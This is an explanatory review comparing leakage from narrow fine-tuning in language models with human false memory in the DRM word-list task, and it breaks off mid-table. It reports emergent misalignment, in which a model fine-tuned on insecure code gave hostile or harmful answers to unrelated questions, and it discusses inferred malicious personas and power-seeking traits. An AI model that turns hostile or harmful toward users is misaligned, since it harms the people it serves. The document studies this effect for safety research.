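# How narrow fine-tuning leaks into unrelated model behaviour: association, false recall and the evidence from language models

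## What leakage from narrow fine-tuning is

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a new subject, task or manner, and they often find that it also changes the model's answers on matters the examples didn't cover. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful text in which joy has the colour vermilion, and the model then gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on their work, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

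Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on examples of a single task, topic or habit. Leakage is a change that this training causes in the model's answers to prompts outside that task or topic. It looks a little like a well-known error in human memory. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often recall the word "sleep", which was not on the list but is strongly associated with the words that were. Researchers disagree about whether leakage arises in a similar way or whether the model learns some general rule from its examples and applies it everywhere.

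### Weights, probabilities and fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model attaches a probability to every word in its vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of four words, these might come to 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program picks a word in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and enough repetitions make a whole answer. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters for leakage.)

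The model calculates these probabilities from scores. The same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives the four words scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A formula called softmax converts each score to a probability by raising the constant e to the power of the score and dividing the result by the total for every word. For "all", that is 3.32 out of 7.49, or 0.44. Because the probabilities always add up to one, an increase in one word's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. This is how vermilion can replace an answer that the model used to give with confidence.

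The scores come from a neural network, a long series of simple calculations. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and training sets their values. Large models have billions of weights. During training, the model predicts each next word in a text, and a loss function measures the error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the process repeats on more text. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on new examples after the original training has ended. Some fine-tuning methods adjust every weight, and others adjust only some of them.

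Leakage is possible because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Fine-tuning that makes "vermilion" a more likely completion of "joy is most often associated with the color" also changes weights the model uses to complete "the color of the sand typically is". Ordinary fine-tuning has no built-in check on the sand answer, because the loss is computed only on the fine-tuning examples and does not rise if that answer gets worse.

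Even tiny corrections to a model can do harm. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves under certain assumptions that keeping the weights close to their starting values does not by itself keep other answers from changing. How much another answer changes depends on how far its prompt relies on the same weights, in the same way, as the corrected prompt, and this varies a great deal among prompts.

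### Internal activations and cosine similarity

Researchers who want to know how alike two prompts are to a model can look at what happens inside it. The network begins by replacing each token with a vector, which is just a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024 of them. Each layer of the network then turns these lists into new ones, until the last layer yields the scores for the next word. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its internal activations. Weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next unless someone trains the model again, whereas the activations are new for every text. (Psychologists also speak of activation, but they mean the readiness of a concept in a person's mind.)

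Texts and words with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. In a plot of word vectors that Jurafsky and Martin print, "sweet" sits close to "honey", "juice" and "candy", and further from "fried" and "soup". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To get it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

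cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose activations had only two numbers each, and a prompt about sand gave (3, 4), a prompt about polluted water (4, 3) and a request for computer code (4, −3). For sand and water, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. As vectors, both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For sand and code, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling the water vector to (8, 6) would change neither cosine, because the cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. It ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

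Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, which is 0.04 between sand and water and 1 between sand and code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to measure how far a test prompt is from the average of the training prompts, with activations taken from the model before fine-tuning. The distance reflects whatever the network responds to at that layer, which can include a text's form as well as its subject. For three sets of bad advice, Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts were closer to the training data than prompts with little room for choice, such as a request to translate a sentence.

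### Logical connection and association

Sun and colleagues remark that the vermilion text has no logical connection to the prompts it affected. Two statements are logically connected when the truth of one bears on the truth of the other. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) give the example of a person who thinks that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet, and so comes to think that the streets are wet.

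The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* defines an association as a link between two concepts such that bringing one to mind brings up the other directly, with no reasoning in between, as "salt" brings up "pepper". Thinking of toucans on hearing "green" does not amount to judging that any toucan is green. An association can also be stronger in one direction than the other. If a person associates "toucan" with little except "green", but associates "green" with grass, tea, moss and Ireland as well, "toucan" will bring "green" to mind faster than the reverse.

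Either link can exist without the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a bizarre psychology experiment that leaves its subject associating the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode, though neither has any bearing on the other. The fact that 17 times 23 is 391 implies that 391 is not prime, yet for most people neither thought calls up the other. The two links can also lead to different thoughts in the same situation. Suppose you hear your front door open, and the person who usually opens it unannounced is a nosy landlord. Habit brings the landlord to mind, but you know that the landlord is abroad, so you infer that your roommate is home.

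Two thoughts are often linked by both inference and association. Bananas are yellow, so "I will eat a banana" supports "I will eat something yellow", and a person who has the two thoughts every evening will also come to associate them. It is then hard to tell which link led from one thought to the other. An experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, shows how to tell them apart. People read a sentence of the form "if p then q", then saw p for a twentieth of a second, masked so that they were not aware of it. This made q easier for them to process. A hidden q did not do the same for p, which does not follow from it. The opening sentence had brought both to mind, so a plain association between them should have helped in both directions.

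A language model has no stream of thought to report, so "association" in models has to be measured by proxy. Two common measures are how much one text raises the probability of certain words in what follows, and how close two texts are in the model's internal activations. By either measure, sentences about the colour of joy and the colour of sand are clearly associated, since both call for a colour word.

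### What counts as leakage and what does not

Researchers have not settled on terms for these effects. Awasthi and colleagues measure "fine-tuning spillover" as half the average squared difference between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, over a chosen range of prompts. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, use "spillover" for the change in one trait, such as power-seeking, when they strengthen another. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses "leakage" more narrowly, for cases where a trained trait appears even though the prompt lacks the made-up word that was supposed to trigger it. Betley's group named the insecure-code effect "emergent misalignment", a term that covers only harmful changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) restricts that term further, to cases where both the prompt and the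 content of the answer lie outside the training domain. A model that put insecure code in a reply about dinner would show leakage but not emergent misalignment in this sense.

Leakage is most easily confused with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network could do before. A damaged model also answers unrelated questions differently, but leakage carries over something in keeping with the training examples, such as a word, a habit or an attitude. When the vermilion model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", it kept the old knowledge and added the new word. Other cases are less clear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that broad misalignment may be entangled with forgetting, since the harmful answers come from a model previously trained to be safe, and the new training may simply have undone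 that.

Hunter and colleagues found a related complication they call drift. Across many training runs, their models changed in characteristic ways regardless of which trait the training targeted. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, moved back towards its base model, the version that exists before training as an assistant. If a control run on other material produces the same change, the content of the examples did not cause it.

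Generalization that developers want is harder to separate from leakage because the mechanism is the same. Before instruction tuning, early GPT models might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on a large collection of sample instructions and responses. Jurafsky and Martin note that the model seems to learn to follow instructions in general, including kinds it never saw in training. This change also extends beyond the trained examples, but it does not count as leakage because the developers wanted it and varied the examples to bring it about.

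Developers should want some further changes, even if nobody planned them. If fine-tuning teaches a model that a company has moved its head office from Lyon to Rome, the model should also change its answer about which country the office is in. That new answer is right because it follows logically from the move, whereas no such connection makes vermilion a correct answer about sand.

Words in the current prompt can also skew an answer without any fine-tuning. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". For a man who liked koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. They call this "semantic leakage". The name can cause confusion with leakage from fine-tuning, but a prompt changes only the model's activations, not its weights, and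 the effect is gone when the conversation ends. Leakage from fine-tuning is stored in the weights and appears in a new conversation whose prompt contains no trace of the training material.

The two effects have something in common. Hunter and colleagues raised traits in models by several methods and compared the side effects on other traits. The side effects of an instruction in the prompt matched those of fine-tuning fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt did about as well on a base model (0.67) but poorly on the instruction-tuned version of the same model (0.16). Prompting is therefore only a rough guide to what fine-tuning will do, and it is a poor guide for some models.

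### The two accounts

On the associative account, leakage affects other prompts in proportion to how strongly the model links them with the training data. Training a model on text that pairs joy with vermilion makes it more likely to produce "vermilion" in response to prompts it already links with colours, much as hearing one word makes a related word come to mind more easily. Sun and colleagues call the effect "priming", a term from experimental psychology. Li and colleagues argue for a version of this account in which the distance between the model's internal activations measures the strength of the link.

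According to the inference account, leakage occurs because the model adopts a general rule, belief or character that would explain the training data. A malicious programmer might hand over insecure code without a warning, and a model that adopts this character will be hostile about other things too. In the "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, as Hunter and colleagues summarise it, a model learns a range of characters from its original training text, and later training changes how likely each one is to answer as the assistant.

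Some versions of the inference account don't involve a character. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues that a network fits the examples more stably and with lower loss by being harmful in general than by being harmful only in the trained task. Inference also doesn't have to be deliberate reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people draw many inferences quickly and without awareness, and a model could likewise arrive at a rule during training without putting it into words.

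The accounts also differ over what "no logical connection" means. Insecure code is evidence about the sort of author who would write it, and therefore about what that author's next answer will be like, even though it has no bearing on whether any claim about philosophy or dinner is true. A general rule of this kind is harder to find for the vermilion text.

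## False recall in people: the experiments and the theories

### The DRM task

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, people hear a list of words at a steady pace. One list of 15 words includes "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream", "blanket", "snore" and "drowsy". After a warning not to guess, people write down every word they can remember, in any order. Many also write "sleep", which is related to the listed words but was not on the list. Psychologists call this word the critical lure.

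After studying several lists, each with its own lure, people usually take a recognition test. They see words one at a time and judge whether each is old (on one of the lists) or new. Some of the words come from the lists, some are lures, and some are unrelated to either. The unrelated words give a baseline, since people call a few of them old too.

Experimenters build each list from free-association norms, which record the first word people think of when they read another word. The words on the "sleep" list are among those people most often gave in response to "sleep".

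James Deese published the first version of the task in 1959. He read 36 lists of 12 words to 50 students, who tried to recall each list straight after hearing it. After hearing the associates of "needle", 42% of the students recalled the word itself, but none recalled "butterfly" after hearing its associates. Deese was more interested in how associations help people recall words that were on the list, and other psychologists paid the paper little attention until Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995. With six of Deese's most effective lists, their students recalled the lure 40% of the time. In a second experiment, with 24 lists of 15 words, students recalled lures about as often as words from the middle of the lists. Roediger and McDermott also asked them whether they remembered hearing each word they recognised or simply knew it had been on the list. The students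 said they remembered hearing 72% of the lures they recognised.

Thousands of experiments have followed. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) review this work in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* and describe the effect as highly replicable. It appears with as few as four or five related words and in languages as different as Romanian and Chinese, and it can last for weeks or months. It can still occur when people know about the task. Tringali and Huff (2025) write in *Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed to both directly related and mediated lists* that false recall can exceed 50% and false recognition can come close to 80%.

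Rates like these come from lists that keep the associates of one lure together, but false recognition also occurs when the associates are spread across lists. In *Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory*, Arima, Yukihiro and Hattori (2018) gave Japanese students six lists of ten words. Those who studied ordinary DRM lists called 53% of the lures old, against 9% of unrelated words. Other students studied the same words shuffled across the six lists and still called 45% of the lures old.

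### Which lists produce false recall

Experimenters build all DRM lists in much the same way, but some lists rarely produce false recall. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of people falsely recalled each of "window", "sleep", "smell" and "doctor", while 10% falsely recalled "king". The lists for "sweet" and "bitter" share several words, such as "sour", "taste" and "chocolate", but 54% of people falsely recalled "sweet" and 1% falsely recalled "bitter".

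In *Associative Processes in False Recall and False Recognition*, Robinson and Roediger (1997) varied the number of associates on the list. In one experiment the length of the list varied too, and in another they kept it constant by adding unrelated filler words. False recall of the lure rose steadily with the number of associates in both. The filler words made people recall fewer of the real list words but had no effect on false recall. False recall therefore seems to depend on the total strength of the associations in a list, not on their average.

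The direction of the associations also matters. Backward association strength is how often the list words bring the lure to mind, and forward association strength is how often the lure brings the list words to mind. (The names are easy to mix up, because "forward" starts from the lure, which people never study.) For example, people who read "Excedrin", a brand of painkiller, often think of a headache or aspirin, but people who read "headache" hardly ever think of Excedrin.

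Deese found a correlation of 0.87 between a list's average backward strength and the rate at which people recalled its lure. When Roediger's group later analysed 55 lists, the correlation was 0.73, and no other property of the lists predicted false recall as well. The group also found that people falsely recalled the lure less often on lists whose words they remembered well (a correlation of −0.43).

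The effect of forward strength has been harder to judge because experimenters choose list words by their forward strength, so most standard lists fall within a narrow range, which can hide a real effect. Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, made 28 six-word lists that varied widely in forward strength. They wrote two lists for each of 14 themes, one with strong forward links to its three lures and one with weak links, and kept average backward strength about equal. Forty students each studied 14 lists at two seconds per word and then judged 168 words as old or new.

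The students called 73% of the studied words old and about 6% of the unrelated words. They called 20.1% of the lures old when forward strength was high and 18.6% when it was low, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the 84 lures, false recognition correlated 0.05 with forward strength and 0.66 with backward strength. The lure "Excedrin" had the highest forward strength and a backward strength of zero, and no student falsely recognised it. "Death" had weak forward links to its list (sad, end, funeral, bury, heaven, grave) but strong backward ones, and 40% of the students who studied that list falsely recognised it. "Death" is also the more common word, and the students made more errors on common words, so backward strength may not account for the whole difference between the two lures.

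With only 40 students, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate difference between the two kinds of list. The analysis of individual lures had an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation with forward strength, and it found none. Some earlier experiments, including two by Arndt, found that forward strength mattered. The evidence for backward strength is far more consistent, although there are exceptions. The "king" list, for example, has strong backward links but produces very little false recall.

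Similarity in meaning affects false memory in a way that association norms don't capture. Coane and colleagues made two lists for each lure and matched them for backward strength. For "dog", one list had associated words such as "bone" and "bark", and the other had similar animals such as "cat" and "wolf". They found that people formed more false memories from the lists of similar things. The same happened with 120 older adults, and with six-word lists that people were tested on immediately.

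### Mediated lists and warnings

A DRM list has an obvious theme, so people might recall "sleep" because they noticed the theme. In *The effects of mediated word lists on false recall and recognition*, Huff and Hutchison (2011) designed lists without an obvious theme. For the lure "snow", they started with its associates and replaced each with a word that brings the associate to mind but is not associated with snow. For example, they replaced "ski" with "slope", "sleigh" with "reindeer" and "flake" with "corn". These are called mediated lists because an unseen word connects each list word to the lure.

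Forty students studied 24 mediated lists in pairs. After each pair, half the students spent a minute recalling the words and the other half did arithmetic. Students almost never recalled a lure. But on a later recognition test, those who had done the recall task called lures "old" more often than unrelated words, by 10 percentage points. For those who had done arithmetic, the gap was 2 points, which could easily be chance. Huff and Hutchison suggest that trying to recall "slope" and "reindeer" brought "ski" and "sleigh" to mind, which then made "snow" seem familiar.

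Tringali and Huff found a mediated effect without any recall task between study and test. Their 91 students studied six ordinary and six mediated lists of 15 words each, with each list in red or blue letters. They called 75% of the ordinary lures old, 53% of the mediated lures and 44% of control words from lists they had not studied. Subtracting that very high baseline leaves a mediated effect of about 9 points, compared with 31 for ordinary lists. The students also had to choose a colour for every word they called old. For mediated lures, they chose the colour of the related list 30% of the time and the other colour 23% of the time. Apparently, people can attribute details of a list to a lure that has no direct association with it.

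Warnings reduce false recall, but don't eliminate it, when people can work out which word to avoid. In an experiment that Coane and colleagues describe, people studied either ordinary or mediated lists, then did arithmetic, recalled the list, recalled it with a warning about the lure, or tried to guess the lure. Warned people and guessers later recognised fewer lures from ordinary lists than people who had simply recalled the list, but more lures from mediated lists. Hardly anyone could guess the mediated lures, so people had no particular word to guard against, and searching for one probably brought the lure closer to mind.

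### Activation-monitoring theory

According to activation-monitoring theory, false recall happens when the lure becomes active in memory and the person then mistakes the source of that activity. The idea of activation comes from a network model that Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975, in which each concept is a node joined by paths to related concepts, with shorter paths for stronger associations. Reading "bed" activates its node, and some of the activation spreads along the paths to "sleep", "pillow" and other neighbours, and then, more weakly, to their neighbours. Activation from several words adds up when their paths meet at the same node, and it fades with time.

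Evidence that activation spreads between related words comes from tasks in which people don't have to remember anything. People respond faster to "table" after "chair" than after "pencil", which is called semantic priming. "Lion" even speeds up responses to "stripes", presumably by way of "tiger". On a DRM list, some activation spreads from each of the fifteen words to the same lure. The theory treats backward strength as a measure of how much activation spreads from each word.

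An active lure does not have to become a false memory. When "sleep" comes to mind during the test, the person still has to decide whether it was on the list or was only a thought. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and people do it by checking for details that usually come with a real event, such as the sound of the experimenter's voice. The check takes effort and can fail if the lure comes with convincing details of its own, as happened with the coloured lists.

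This theory explains a large share of the findings. It predicts that false recall increases with the number of associates and with backward strength, and that filler words make little difference. It also predicts no effect of forward strength, since people never study the lure, so no activation starts there. Mediated lists are its best evidence, because activation can take two steps through the network even if a person sees no theme. Spreading activation should also be automatic, and in *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, people falsely recognised lures even when each list word appeared for just 20 milliseconds. Older adults, who tend to be worse at source monitoring, make more of these errors than younger adults, as the theory predicts if activation declines less with age than source monitoring does.

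The theory explains lasting false memories less well. Activation from a word, or even a whole list, usually fades quickly, but people still recognise lures months later. Huff and Hutchison describe a reply from Michelle Meade and colleagues, who argue that when people deliberately try to remember a list, they reactivate the network of associations they formed while studying it. This fits the result that mediated lures became familiar only after a recall test. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because the activation can now come from either the study session or the test.

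The "dog" list containing "cat" and "wolf" produced more errors than the one containing "bone" and "bark", although the two had equal backward strength. If backward strength measures activation, they should have produced equal numbers of errors. Coane and colleagues suggest that activation might spread through shared features as well as through associations. They also found that the extra errors disappeared when people had correctly guessed the lure. Part of the effect may therefore come from monitoring, because lures from lists of similar things are harder to identify and so harder to reject.

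### Fuzzy-trace theory

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory explains false recall without a network. In this theory, people store two memories of an experience at the same time. A verbatim memory holds the exact word and the details of its presentation, and a gist memory holds the general meaning. Someone who reads "tired" might store the word itself and also something like "lack of energy". After the whole list, the gist might be "words about sleeping", which "sleep" fits. A person who relies on gist will mistake the lure for a list word. Verbatim memory can prevent this, because someone who clearly remembers reading "tired" and "drowsy" can tell that "sleep" was not one of the words. Brainerd and Reyna call this recollection rejection.

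The theory explains why false memories outlast memories of the real words, since verbatim memories fade faster than gist. It also explains why "cat" and "wolf" lead to more false memories of "dog" than "bone" and "bark" do, because similar animals give a more coherent gist. Its strongest support comes from an experiment by Brainerd and colleagues, which Coane and colleagues summarise. Brainerd's group made 120 four-word lists and had people rate how well each conveyed a common meaning. These ratings predicted false recognition whether backward strength was high or low, but backward strength predicted it only for lists with a weak gist.

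This result matters because association and meaning usually go together. Words that strongly bring a lure to mind are often synonyms of it or belong to the same category, so gist may partly explain why backward strength predicts false recall on ordinary lists. Tringali and Huff, who favour an associative explanation for mediated lists, accept that no experiment can completely separate association from gist.

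Keith Hutchison and David Balota came close by using words with two meanings. One of their lists led to "fall" through "stumble" and "trip" as well as through "autumn" and "leaves". The second set of words adds to the backward strength but confuses the gist, so fuzzy-trace theory predicts that it will add less to false recall than more words with the original meaning would. Hutchison and Balota found that it added just as much. Mixing the two meanings did not reduce false recall either, compared with presenting one after the other. When Huff and others later repeated the comparison with a delay before the test, people who had studied one meaning after the other made more false recalls than people who had studied them mixed, as one would expect if verbatim memory had faded and left the clearer gist behind. The theory may therefore hold only after a delay.

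Mediated lists are a more serious problem for fuzzy-trace theory. "Slope", "reindeer" and "corn" share no gist that people can identify, but studying them makes "snow" seem familiar. Coane and colleagues could not see how the theory would account for this. They also note that if lists of similar things have a stronger gist, their lures should be easy to guess, but people found them harder to guess. In Beato and Arndt's experiment, false recognition was not reliably related to how closely the list words were connected with one another, which some researchers use as a stand-in for gist.

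### Global matching and MINERVA 2

In global-matching models, each studied word leaves its own trace. Nothing happens to the lure during study, and people don't extract a theme. At the test, memory compares the test word with every trace at once and adds up the matches, and a high total makes the word feel familiar. The lure "sleep" feels familiar because it partly matches many traces.

Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2, a computer model from the 1980s, makes this precise. It represents a word as a list of features, each with the value 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is missing. The similarity between a test word P and the stored trace T of word number i is:

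S(i) = [P(1) × T(i,1) + P(2) × T(i,2) + … ] / N(i)

Here P(1) is the value of the test word's first feature, T(i,1) is the value of the same feature in the trace, and N(i) is the number of features that are not zero in both. The model cubes each similarity and adds up the results to get the test word's familiarity:

familiarity = S(1)³ + S(2)³ + S(3)³ + …

Cubing makes weak matches count for very little. A similarity of 1 stays at 1, but a similarity of one third shrinks to 0.04.

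Suppose that words have six features and that "sleep" has the value 1 on all of them. Someone studies "bed", which differs from "sleep" only on the first feature, "rest", which differs only on the second, and "tired", which differs only on the third. The similarity between "sleep" and each trace is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and its cube is 0.30. Adding the three cubes gives "sleep" a familiarity of 0.89. "Bed" matches its own trace, which contributes 1. It differs from "rest" and from "tired" on two features each, so each similarity is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, and the two cubes together add 0.07. The total for "bed" is 1.07, slightly more than for the lure, "sleep". A word that agreed with each trace on three features and differed on the other three would score zero.

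With six studied words, each differing from "sleep" on a different feature, the lure's familiarity doubles to 1.78, while the familiarity of "bed" rises only to 1.19. The lure now feels more familiar than the words people studied. This matches some recognition tests, in which people call lures old at least as often as list words. Filler words barely change the lure's familiarity because their similarity to it is close to zero.

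Global matching explains some results that are hard to explain with the other theories. People form false memories of nonsense words and abstract pictures after studying similar ones. These items aren't in a network of concepts and have no obvious gist, but they share features. The formula also predicts the extra errors from "cat" and "wolf", because these animals share more features with a dog than a bone does.

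However, the formula is symmetrical, so comparing "sleep" with the trace of "bed" gives the same number as comparing "bed" with a trace of "sleep". If associations reflect shared features, forward and backward strength should both predict false recognition, but Beato and Arndt found that only backward strength did. Supporters of global matching can cite other experiments, including Arndt's, in which forward strength did matter. Resolving the disagreement depends largely on which results hold up in larger samples.

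Matching models need an extra assumption to explain mediated lists, because "faucet" and "river" have little in common except water. In Hintzman's model, a partial match can call up the rest of a trace, and Coane and colleagues suggest that this might be enough to make "river" familiar after a list with "faucet" on it. Tringali and Huff object that trying to guess the lure made people recognise more mediated lures. Guessing might strengthen associations, but it does not change which features two words share, so a matching model does not explain the increase. Another weakness of these models is that researchers can fit many results after the fact by choosing suitable features, so the models are only really tested when someone measures the features beforehand.

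### A proposal for a unified theory

Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, start from what people do at the moment of recognition. They argue that the DRM task involves the same processes as two other memory tests. In one, people must notice small changes such as "frog" becoming "frogs", and in the other they must tell a picture they studied from a similar one. In each test, a person might falsely recollect a lure, with details of an event that never happened. They might also find the lure familiar without recollecting anything, or reject it by recollecting what they actually studied.

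Their model gives the probability that someone calls a lure old as:

P(old | lure) = F + (1 − F − R) × Φ(d/2 − c)

F is the probability of false recollection and R is the probability of rejecting the lure through recollection. Otherwise, the person judges by familiarity. The quantity d is how much more familiar lures are than new words on average, and c is how much familiarity the person requires before saying "old". Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. People judge new words by familiarity alone, and call one old with probability Φ(−d/2 − c). If F is 0.2, R is 0.1, d is 1 and c is 0.5, people call a lure old with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.55, and a new word old with probability 0.16.

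To estimate these quantities, researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer, often on a six-point scale. The model assumes that false recollection makes people sure a word is old and that rejection through recollection makes them sure it is new. Familiarity produces answers across the whole scale. Parks and colleagues fitted the model to 20 sets of published results from 11 studies, and it closely matched the patterns of confidence. In one DRM experiment, lures with strong links to the list produced more false recollection and more false familiarity than lures with weak links, but rejection stayed the same. Older adults who took the picture test had more false recollections than younger adults and rejected fewer lures, while familiarity hardly differed. A theory that attributes all errors to a single tendency could not easily explain why these quantities change separately.

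In another DRM study, which scanned people's brains during the test, Parks and colleagues estimated false recollection at about zero, so the errors came from familiarity. Roediger and McDermott's students, by contrast, said they remembered most of the lures they recognised. The fits use group averages, and Parks and colleagues say a proper test will need data from individuals.

Their theory unifies three kinds of test more than it unifies the explanations of false memory. It assumes that lures feel familiar because their features match something in memory, much as in MINERVA 2. But the equation contains only the amount of familiarity, which could be the same if activation had spread from the list words or if people had stored a gist.

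## What the theories of false recall predict about a fine-tuned model

Comparing leakage with false recall requires a counterpart in fine-tuning for each part of the DRM task. The training examples correspond to the studied words, and a prompt on an unrelated matter corresponds to the memory test. The lure corresponds to a behaviour that the examples never showed, such as hostility after training on insecure code. Backward association strength corresponds to how much the training examples, when placed in a prompt, raise the original model's probability of producing that behaviour.

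This mapping is an analogy made for this comparison, not an established theory of fine-tuning. Related work doesn't involve fine-tuning. For example, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports false alarms to DRM lures in a text-embedding model that received no further training.

The insecure code example fits the mapping better than the vermilion example does. "Vermilion" was in the training text, so it corresponds to a studied word, and the mistake is using it for sand. That is more like remembering a word from one list as part of another.

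### Where the analogy breaks down

In the theory of spreading activation, activation is brief and doesn't change the link between "bed" and "sleep", whereas fine-tuning changes the links. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) points out that the theory has no mechanism for learning associations from experience, because researchers build the network by hand. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives evidence that fine-tuning on new facts mostly alters a model's feed-forward layers, which store associations. The model's attention patterns, which control how it draws on earlier words, change much less. Spreading activation is less like fine-tuning than like semantic leakage, the temporary effect of a prompt such as the one about the man who likes yellow.

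The test given to people also measures memory of an event, while the test given to the model measures general knowledge. A person who wrongly says that "sleep" was on the list still knows what sleep is, but a model that says sand is vermilion is wrong about sand. People can misremember an event without getting general facts wrong because they store particular events separately from general knowledge. A language model keeps no separate record of the fine-tuning examples to show where "vermilion" came from.

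### Catastrophic interference and complementary learning systems

A theory of how the brain learns offers a closer parallel, in which a language model is like a neocortex without a hippocampus. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argue in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that people have two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores particular events, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems* explains that the hippocampus gives even similar events distinct codes, but the neocortex gives similar things overlapping codes, which helps people generalise. Some of the evidence for two systems comes from a patient known as HM, who lost much of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain. He could barely form new memories of events,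 but his intellect and older memories survived.

The theory partly answers a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found in 1989. They trained a small neural network on pairs of words such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then on a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". People who learn both lists can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and it is the same problem as catastrophic forgetting in language models.

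McClelland and colleagues then produced something closer to leakage. They trained a network on facts about plants and animals until similar things produced similar internal patterns, then taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network began to answer that all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, could swim but not fly. Its answers became much worse for birds but slightly better for fish. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned the new facts more slowly, but they hardly interfered with the old ones.

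Narrow fine-tuning resembles training the network on penguins alone. The network's pattern for a robin overlaps with its pattern for a penguin, so changing the weights behind its answers about penguins also changes its answers about robins. The same change makes it stop answering that a robin can fly and start answering that a robin can swim, so forgetting and leakage can have a single cause.

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, repeated the experiment with a simpler network and a sparrowhawk, which was small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk. Training on the sparrowhawk alone caused severe errors about the other birds and milder ones about fish. It had no effect on plants, which shared no features with the new bird. The network quickly learned most of what it needed by treating the sparrowhawk as an average bird, which did no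 harm. Learning the remaining details caused the errors because it required changes to weights that all the animals shared. In an earlier simulation, a new bird and a new fish with no unusual features caused very little interference.

Overlapping patterns can also produce answers that look like reasoning. The 1995 network learned that a sparrow is a bird while still training on the old facts. It then gave the right answers about what a sparrow can do, although nobody had taught it those answers or given it a rule about birds. It did so because its pattern for the sparrow was close to its patterns for the robin and canary. An answer that fits a general rule is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted that rule.

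### Training examples as evidence

*The persona selection model* makes the inference account more specific by treating each training example as evidence for the characters that would probably have given the trained answer.

Suppose the original model gives a careful assistant a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%. Suppose also that a careful assistant would write a certain piece of insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.0099 for the careful assistant and 0.005 for the malicious one, so after one example the malicious character has 0.005 out of 0.0149, or 34%. After a second example it has 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it about equally often, and the examples would have changed nothing. (The numbers are invented, and training does not literally perform this calculation. The claim is that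 its results look as if it did.)

The two accounts give different answers to six questions about leakage:

| Question | Associative account | Result that would count against it | Inference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does leakage grow with association strength? | Yes | Equal leakage on strongly and weakly linked prompts that leave equal room for it | It appears wherever the inferred rule or character would change the answer |
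| Do varied but related examples add up? | Yes, each in line with its own links | No more effect than one kind of example, or far more than the sum | They do more than add up, because variety rules out narrow explanations |
| Does the direction of association matter? | Links from the training data to the untrained behaviour matter most | Links in the other direction predict leakage equally well | What matters is how far the examples favour one rule or character over others |
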